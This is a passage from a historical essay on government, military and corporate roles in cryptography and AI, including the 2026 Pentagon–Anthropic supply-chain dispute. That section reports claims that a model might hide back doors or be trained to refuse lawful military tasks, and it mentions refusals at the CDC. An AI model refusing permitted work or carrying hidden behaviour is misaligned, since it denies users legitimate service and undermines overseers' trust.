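At Inman's request, the American Council on Education brought the two sides together. In 1981 its study group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them, and leave out material if the agency persuaded them to. One member, George Davida, dissented; the government had briefly put a secrecy order on his patent application in 1978. Some authors sent in their papers, but they could ignore the agency's advice. The cryptographers had no reason to keep quiet comparable to the fear of a German bomb that led physicists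 to censor themselves in 1940.

The NSA had more power over products. Companies needed a licence to export encryption, and by the early 1990s the government would readily approve mass-market software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found the correct one in eight days using ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a program, so the export limit weakened software at home as well. The limit also did little to stop the spread of strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

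### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with a strong secret cipher. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the built-in key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect the two halves, decrypt the block and listen.

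This would have given citizens better protection than most of them had and kept wiretaps working. But buyers had to trust the government with their keys, and foreign customers had little reason to do so. Criminals could use other encryption. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T, found a flaw in how a receiving chip checked the block: it used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 values. A user could try fake blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. The government bought several thousand of the telephones, but few others did, and the scheme was defunct by 1996.

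That year, a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Most of its members had received classified briefings, so the NSA could not dismiss them as uninformed. Companies were losing foreign sales and needed encryption for online payments. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on publishing source code violated free speech. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

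The Irish Times calls the NSA's efforts a full-scale campaign to restrict the technology, but the agency also adopted it. By the late 1980s, it was supplying officials with the STU-III, a secure telephone that used public-key methods. A later tribute from the US Department of Defense, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, acknowledges that Diffie's ideas are the foundation of most everyday internet security.

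The argument about police access continued. In *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016), Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, opposed both banning encryption and mandating back doors. He still wanted companies to hand over readable data under a warrant where they practicably could, because terrorists and child abusers used the same services as everyone else. He thought elected representatives should decide how to balance this against privacy. By 2016 the agencies were asking the companies that ran the systems for help.

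### What the NSA knew about DES

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with advice from the NSA, and in 1977 it became the American government's standard for encrypting unclassified data. It used a 56-bit key and substitution tables that replaced small groups of bits with others. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and outsiders suspected that the agency had hidden a back door in them.

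In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new way to attack such ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences appear more often than they would by chance, which reveals information about the key. The attack quickly broke many ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well, and even small changes to its tables made DES much weaker.

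Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. His team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. The NSA knew about it too, and asked IBM to keep quiet because the method worked against many other ciphers. Academic cryptographers had studied DES for about fifteen years, looking for a hidden weakness in the tables, without realising that IBM had chosen them to resist this attack.

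Their complaint about the key was sounder. Diffie and Hellman argued in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. In *Steven Levy*, an online discussion of his history of the subject, Levy (2001) calls the short key the only "hole" in DES. His government sources told him that the NSA had underestimated how widely people would use the cipher and later regretted having no other limit on it.

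Outsiders therefore misjudged the agencies' lead twice, by six years or more in public-key cryptography and by sixteen in differential cryptanalysis. In both cases they learned this only because insiders chose to tell them, so there may be other, undisclosed leads. But the agencies were not ahead everywhere. Ellis admits that GCHQ had not anticipated Merkle and Hellman's system. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which the DES tables resist much less well. Either the NSA had not thought of it by the 1970s, or it decided not to tell IBM.

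## Artificial intelligence from ARPA grants to the disputes of 2026

For decades the Pentagon provided much of the money for American research on artificial intelligence, and universities did most of the work. Private companies, known as frontier AI companies, now fund and build the most capable models, and the armed forces buy access to them. A military that buys access has to accept the seller's terms, negotiate better ones or find another seller. In 2026 a dispute over such terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies, went to two courts, with opposite results.

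### ARPA's grants and Strategic Computing

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, helped pay for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. In the 1960s the Pentagon became the field's main American funder through its research agency, ARPA. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT about $2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group, and it soon supported groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. ARPA's managers picked researchers they trusted and let them choose their own problems, such as playing chess or stacking toy blocks with a robot arm.

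Congress included the Mansfield Amendment in the defence law for 1970, limiting the Pentagon to research directly related to a military function. ARPA was renamed DARPA in 1972, the D standing for "Defense", and its managers asked for results sooner. The agency funded research on speech recognition from 1971 to 1976. A Carnegie Mellon program met the target of recognising about a thousand words, but it was slow and accepted only a rigid grammar, and DARPA declined to fund a follow-up project.

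In 1983, just after Japan had announced a large computing programme, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, its most ambitious attempt to direct AI towards military uses. Over ten years it spent about $1 billion, paying companies and universities to develop chips, software and three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

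Much of the software consisted of expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. These systems can work well in a narrow field but fail in cases that no rule covers, which are common on a battlefield. The vehicle could follow a road slowly but never became a useful scout. In the late 1980s DARPA cut its spending on AI and moved money to faster computers.

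The programme still trained researchers, and some military AI worked. DART, a transport scheduling program that DARPA helped fund, went into use during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis. DARPA officials later claimed that its savings repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years, but this deserves some caution because the agency was assessing its own spending.

### How companies took the lead

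The approach that replaced hand-written rules came mostly from universities. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, multiplying them by adjustable values called weights. To train it, researchers show the network an example, measure the error in its answer and change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to calculate these rates. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto the following year, partly because he disliked relying on military money.

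The method needed more data and computing power than anyone had in 1986. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. The cards suited the work because drawing a game and training a network both require many simple multiplications at once. In a public competition, their network's error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. This was spin-on before the military was involved, because gamers had paid to develop the chips.

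Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013. Four years later Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that later language models use. Companies had the computing power to train ever larger versions, and universities could not keep up. According to Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025), industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024.

DARPA continued to contribute in smaller ways. Its races for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005 brought together people who later built Google's cars, and a research project it funded at SRI International led to Apple's assistant, Siri. But neither spin-off gave the Pentagon a say in what the companies built next.

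### Money and models in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The closest Pentagon figure is a $33.7 billion request for science, technology and autonomous systems, reported in WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). Neither figure isolates AI, since the companies also build warehouses and ordinary data centres, and the Pentagon's total includes drones and unrelated research. But the companies' figure is more than twenty times the Pentagon's, so counting only AI spending would probably not close the gap.

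A single company can now raise more than the Pentagon's whole request. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The federal government could shape the chip industry in the early 1960s because it bought nearly all of the output, but it has no comparable influence over the AI companies.

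No armed force has disclosed training a frontier model. The American military uses companies' models, sometimes in versions the companies make for it. In 2024 Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot built on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download and run such a model, so an army can adapt one without asking the company that trained it.

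A military could have a secret model, and cryptographers twice underestimated the intelligence agencies' lead. But James Ellis and Clifford Cocks needed only paper and time, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A state would find that much harder to hide, particularly from the companies that sell the chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Benchmark averages can overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it with those tests in mind. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies, many of them Chinese, so their success does not mean that universities have caught up. Academics still study how models work and find their faults, but few universities can afford to train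 a large one.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017, less than five years after the Toronto result. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the project used neural networks to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. The Pentagon turned to Google and other companies for the software because they had the expertise.

Most of Google's staff learned about the contract early in 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. Google's managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and that the contract was worth just $9 million. In June they announced they would not renew it and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

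Like the physicists who refused to put on uniforms for Los Alamos, Google's engineers had bargaining power because their employer needed them and they could work elsewhere. They won their argument with Google but did not stop Maven, which other contractors continued. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

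### Any lawful use

In July 2025 the American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so even the full award, spread over two years, would have brought in about 0.2% of that each year. Losing the contract would not hurt Anthropic much, but being cut off from other customers could.

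The Pentagon then tried to bring every supplier under the same terms. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises. (The Trump administration also calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Defense One (2026) reports that one of them required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also barred the department from using models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interfered with truthful answers.

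The strategy depended on commercial products. The Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil in December to give its three million personnel access to companies' models, and a new Barrier Removal Board could waive any rule that slowed AI down, except those made by Congress (GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Like William Perry, who had told the armed services in 1994 to buy commercial goods where they could, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted commercial products, but he did not want to accept the companies' terms of use.

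On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic, whose models were already on such networks, was not among them. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office objects that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in these contracts, so outsiders could not tell what the other companies had conceded.

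### Anthropic's two exceptions

Most of what is public about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 Anthropic supplied national security users with a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while those terms were in force.

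The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not protect Americans from that surveillance.

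The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses AI because they answer for its operations. Congress and the courts set the limits. Hegseth said that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when needed, and a model whose maker objects to some missions might refuse. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

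Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The two sides also differed over how much control the exceptions would give Anthropic. A prohibition in a contract applies to a category of use and gives the seller no part in particular missions. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to depart from a prohibition. Anthropic could see this as an offer of flexibility, but to a commander it would look more like a company approving an operation.

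### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

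Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, uses similar words but adds the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product, a phrase that later proved important.

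Michael set out the case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that a model could contain hidden biases or back doors, and that Anthropic had become hostile by airing the negotiations in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

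The Pentagon still relied on Anthropic's Claude models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and said humans made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

### Two courts, two laws

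Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, because appeals against the two designations went to different courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that its supporters in Washington included employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the presidential order and the first designation while she heard the case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. It thought that having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war was more serious than a financial risk to one company.

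On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude on military systems. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she struck down the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

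On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical system would fail to engage (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not of an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

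The two rulings conflict less than they seem. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. It read "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA to cover a supplier that acts without malice. The courts did disagree about the facts behind the free speech claim, where one saw retaliation and the other saw a failed negotiation.

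Katsas's point about training is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, but it could train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The evidence that it would is weaker. The main example of refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. Any company could train its model to refuse, so the argument supports testing every company's models at least as strongly as it supports excluding Anthropic.

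In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the reasoning extends, and asks whether a logistics company that will not send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a risk. The firm's clients may have an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. A government that can label a company a security threat for refusing a contract term has considerably more power than an ordinary customer, who can only refuse to buy.

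### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

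That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions broader than the two exceptions in the court record. He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

The financial damage is hard to judge. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business (The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*), and some defence contractors stopped using Claude. But its annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might well have signed.

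### Other ways to influence the companies

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that the government could stop a product without owning or running the company that made it. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Mythos 5 could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Anthropic had released it only to a small group of defenders. Fable 5 was a version for the public. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Harris and Cho recount. The controls took both models off the market for more than two weeks, whereas export rules in the 1990s had only weakened the encryption in American products.

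Most other measures relied on cooperation. Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for the government and companies to evaluate frontier models. Anthropic had briefed officials on an earlier version of Mythos before releasing it to partners in April. The National Security Agency reportedly began using it, even though the Pentagon called Anthropic a threat.

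The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, gives the government AI resources of its own. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to work on problems such as fusion and new materials. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, a civilian agency that inherited the wartime laboratories, runs the mission with help from AI and chip companies. Unlike Leslie Groves's organisation, the mission does not direct the main work in its field, because the companies still decide which frontier models to train.

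On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a voluntary accord with Trump. The signatories accepted internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment gives an intelligence official a larger role in AI policy but does not put him in charge of any company's research.

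### Military-civil fusion in China

China's leaders call the movement of technology between civilian and military users "military-civil fusion". Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and began chairing a commission to oversee it in 2017. The policy encourages the armed forces to buy from private companies, and it encourages universities and defence firms to share research. American officials often say it makes any Chinese company's work available to the army on demand.

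Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they report that most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many founded after 2010, rather than big state-owned defence firms.

A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned defence groups and research institutes with long military ties. But about three quarters of the organisations that won at least two were companies with no declared state ownership.

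Both studies count public contracts, so they miss secret ones and do not show which contracts were worth the most. They still suggest that the Chinese army, like the American one, buys a good deal of its AI from civilian companies. The armies probably differ more in what happens when a company objects. Anthropic sued the American government, won one case and lost the other, and was able to list its shares two months after the loss. A Chinese company would have little chance of winning such a case against the army.

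### Who fills each role in late 2026

Companies now make many of the basic discoveries in AI, and they also use earlier ones from universities. They and their investors pay for frontier models, and their employees build them. Their executives decide which models to train and when to release them, although the June export order showed that the government can interrupt this work. Officials took an interest in AI within a few years of its naming, but more than sixty years of Pentagon funding have not led to a military takeover of the field.

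The dispute is over who decides how AI is used. Claude's users decide what to ask it, within Anthropic's terms, and soldiers decide what to do with the answers. Annett and Giordano, of the National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that bringing commercial models into military networks itself changes who has authority over decisions. The physicists who opposed bombing Japan had no contract that let them set conditions, and the Army held the bombs. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep its models, but it could not stop the Pentagon from signing with eight other companies.

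## What decides who leads

In most of the cases below, the armed forces never directed the main work. Each case is timed from the date in its heading. Radar is timed from the magnetron because the basic discovery was more than half a century older.

| | Fission (1938) | Microwave radar (1940) | Transistors and chips (1947) | Packet networks (early 1960s) | Public-key cryptography (1969) | AI (1956) |
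|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who discovered it** | Chemists in Berlin | Birmingham physicists on an Admiralty contract | Bell Labs | RAND, MIT and a British government laboratory | GCHQ, then Stanford and MIT | Universities, later also companies |
| **Who paid** | US government | British and US governments | AT&T, then military and private buyers | ARPA | British government; American universities and a civilian agency | Mainly ARPA, now companies and investors |
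| **Who did the work** | Universities and companies | MIT and manufacturers | Companies | Universities and one company | GCHQ; universities, then companies | Universities, now companies |
| **Who directed it** | Civilians, then the Army | Civilians | Companies | ARPA's research managers | Researchers, then companies | Researchers, now company executives |
| **Who decided on use** | President and Secretary of War | Commanders | Each buyer | ARPA and the connected sites | Each user, within export rules | Users, within companies' terms |
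| **Government uptake** | 10 months | No separate moment | About half a year | No separate moment | No separate moment at GCHQ | By 1963 |
| **Military takeover** | 3 years 9 months | Never | Never | Never | Never | Not so far |
| **Could they publish?** | Yes, until 1940 | Only after the war | Yes | Yes | Not at GCHQ; yes in America | Mostly |
| **Who led 20 years later** | A civilian commission directed, companies ran the plants, the president controlled the weapons | Companies built sets for armed forces and airports | Companies, with private buyers taking over half of all chips | The Pentagon paid; researchers had a network separate from the military one | Companies, under export rules | The Pentagon paid, universities did the work |

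"Never" in the takeover row applies to the field as a whole. The Pentagon did direct individual projects, such as the VHSIC chip programme. ARPA was also part of the Pentagon, but its research managers let universities publish and choose much of their own work.

Five factors might explain who leads: whether the technology costs more than private funders can afford, whether its developer can keep others from using it, how large the civilian market is, whether the country is at war or fears a rival, and whether the technology has advocates whom officials trust.

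### Cost and excludability

A technology's cost is a better guide to who funds it than to who directs the work. Governments might lead when a technology costs more than any private body can pay. Fission fits this explanation best, because companies agreed to run the uranium and plutonium plants only once the government had taken on the risk. Radar fits it worst, because it cost even more than the bomb and civilians still directed the most advanced research.

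Private companies can also afford larger projects than they once could. Ord estimates that the bomb cost about 0.75% of one year's American GDP, which would be about $225 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion. Four technology companies planned capital spending of more than three times that amount for 2026 alone, although not all of it was for AI.

Excludability is how far the holder of a technology can keep others from reproducing it. If excludability decides who leads, we would expect a state to keep control only of technologies that others cannot copy. Public-key cryptography is the best example, since GCHQ's secrecy could not stop others from doing the same mathematics. The atomic bomb was much harder to copy because the Soviet Union, even with the help of spies, had to find uranium and build reactors.

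Frontier AI fits this pattern worst, because companies control it even though it is fairly excludable. Few organisations can assemble enough chips to train a leading model, and a company can keep the trained model to itself. Excludability protects whoever already holds a technology. The Army held the bomb in 1945 because it owned the plants, just as companies hold the best models because they trained them. The companies' protection is limited, though, since open-weight models have trailed the best ones by only a few months.

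### The civilian market

When civilian customers outspend the military, companies have less reason to accept military direction. Microchips are the clearest example. Once private buyers bought most chips, Intel could stay out of the Pentagon's VHSIC programme.

According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), the Pentagon's research money has lost influence, and private investors mostly back products with low-risk, recurring revenue. Companies therefore build general-purpose AI for the commercial market, and the Pentagon adapts it later.

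Market size explains public-key cryptography least well. Academics took the lead years before a commercial market existed, because the mathematics required very little money. AI also had few customers for decades and depended on the Pentagon. Market size is therefore a better guide to who will lead a mature technology than to who will lead a young one.

### War and trusted advocates

The American bomb is the strongest evidence that war decides who leads. Szilard and Wigner went to the government because they feared a German bomb, and most of the money came after the United States had entered the war. The war's effect on research outlasted the fighting. Draca (2013) describes the Second World War as the start of an era of "organized innovation" centred on defence.

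War makes governments spend more on weapons they expect to have in time to use, and less on everything else. This pressure made the German army give up uranium research, and the Soviet government moved its physicists to more urgent work in 1941 for much the same reason. Fear of a rival in peacetime has had weaker effects. DARPA began Strategic Computing just after Japan announced a large computing programme, but cut its spending on AI a few years later.

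Vannevar Bush is the best example of a trusted advocate. He could bring Roosevelt a credible estimate of what a bomb would take, which Szilard never had. GCHQ is the weakest example, because the agency put aside James Ellis and Clifford Cocks's idea for public-key cryptography even though both men were insiders. A trusted advocate also makes little difference if he asks for nothing, as when Heisenberg declined Albert Speer's offer of particle accelerators.

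Advocates seem to affect when a government acts more than who ends up in charge. The same trusted man, Bush, brought the Army into the bomb project but kept radar research under his own civilian office.

### The argument over spin-off

Scholars have also debated how much civilian technology owes to the military. *Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992) argued that spin-off was never as strong as people believed. It described military and commercial innovation as "two coupled but largely distinct systems" (quoted in Schmid, *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, 2017).

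In their account, commercial firms revise a product every few years as customers respond to it, and make it in large numbers. Weapons makers follow the government's requirements, build in small numbers and support the same design for decades. Secrecy and export controls keep knowledge inside the military system, and demanding specifications make its products too expensive for civilians. Special accounting rules are costly to learn, which discourages new firms from entering defence work and gives established contractors an advantage that encourages them to stay. This account fits the chip industry well after about 1970 but poorly in 1962, when missile guidance chips were similar to those that companies would soon want.

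The economist Vernon Ruttan gave the military much more credit, arguing that its research and purchasing were a major source of commercial technology in aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space. These are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and make many other inventions possible. According to Schmid, Ruttan thought companies would underinvest in them because the benefits spread too widely for any single firm to collect enough to justify the cost, and because development can take decades of steady funding, which private investors rarely provide.

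Ruttan also estimated how long each technology would have taken without military money. He thought the first web browser, which appeared in 1990, would have arrived in 2002. Such estimates are uncertain because they require guessing what AT&T, IBM or a civilian agency would have done with the same engineers. AT&T's laboratory, for example, invented the transistor. Ruttan accepted that a company with a protected monopoly, like AT&T, might invest for the long term, but he thought such companies were becoming rare. In 2006 he doubted that private firms would be an important source of new general-purpose technologies for several decades without substantial public support.

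AI only partly fits that forecast. Public money kept the field going for decades, as he would have expected. But Google's researchers designed the transformer, and companies paid to train the large models that followed, on a scale he did not foresee.

Mowery (2010) takes a more qualified position in *Military R&D and Innovation*, agreeing that armed forces have influenced technology for centuries but stressing that they have done so in different ways at different times. Schmid lists three ways that Mowery identified. The military can fund researchers and institutions whose work also helps civilians, as ARPA did in university computing. It can buy new products, which helps companies improve them, as the Air Force did with chips. Or it can produce a technology that civilians then adopt, such as the radar method for guiding aircraft as they land.

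Only the last of these is spin-off in the strict sense, so Branscomb and Ruttan can both be largely right. Finished military products may seldom reach civilian markets even when military money has greatly helped the industries that serve those markets.

### Does defence research crowd out private research?

Critics of military spending argue that it can hold back civilian technology. If a country has a fixed number of good engineers, a government that hires more of them leaves fewer for everyone else. Engineers' wages then rise, some companies drop their projects, and total research hardly grows. The economist Frank Lichtenberg made this argument about American military spending in the 1980s. But public money could also attract private money. A company can reuse a laboratory that a defence contract paid for, and its scientists keep what they learned.

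Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested these arguments with data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(private research in year t) = α × ln(government-funded research in year t − 1) + controls

Companies do both kinds of research, which differ only in who pays. Government money crowds out private money if α is negative and draws it in if α is positive.

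A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing or rescue ones that are failing. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked for changes in funding that had little to do with an industry's performance. They multiplied each country's total defence research budget by an estimate of each industry's usual share, based on American and French data. When a terrorist attack or a new government raises the defence budget, aerospace can expect much more money and textiles almost no extra, however well either industry is doing.

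Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen's preferred estimate of α is 0.518, so 10% more government-funded research in an industry leads to about 5% more private research the following year. Among more than 12,000 French firms they followed between 1980 and 2015, the estimate was only 0.119 and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The journal version (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) keeps the main result.

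The dollar amounts behind these percentages depend on how much public money an industry already receives. Moretti and colleagues calculate that, at average levels of spending, one extra public dollar brings in $6 of private research. In American aerospace, however, about $3 billion of defence research in 2002 brought in about $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. Public money already made up a large part of aerospace research, so a 10% increase took a large sum.

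Moretti and colleagues tested whether companies were responding to expected weapons orders instead of research money, and found that military wages and non-research purchases did not predict private research. A more serious weakness is that their method loses much of its power once they control for everything that happened in a country in a given year, so some other national change that coincided with defence budgets could explain part of the result. They also did not compare defence research with civilian public research, which might do as well or better.

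When one government paid for more research in an industry, companies in the same industry in similar or nearby countries usually also did more research of their own. The productivity gains were small. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research between 2001 and 2004 added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

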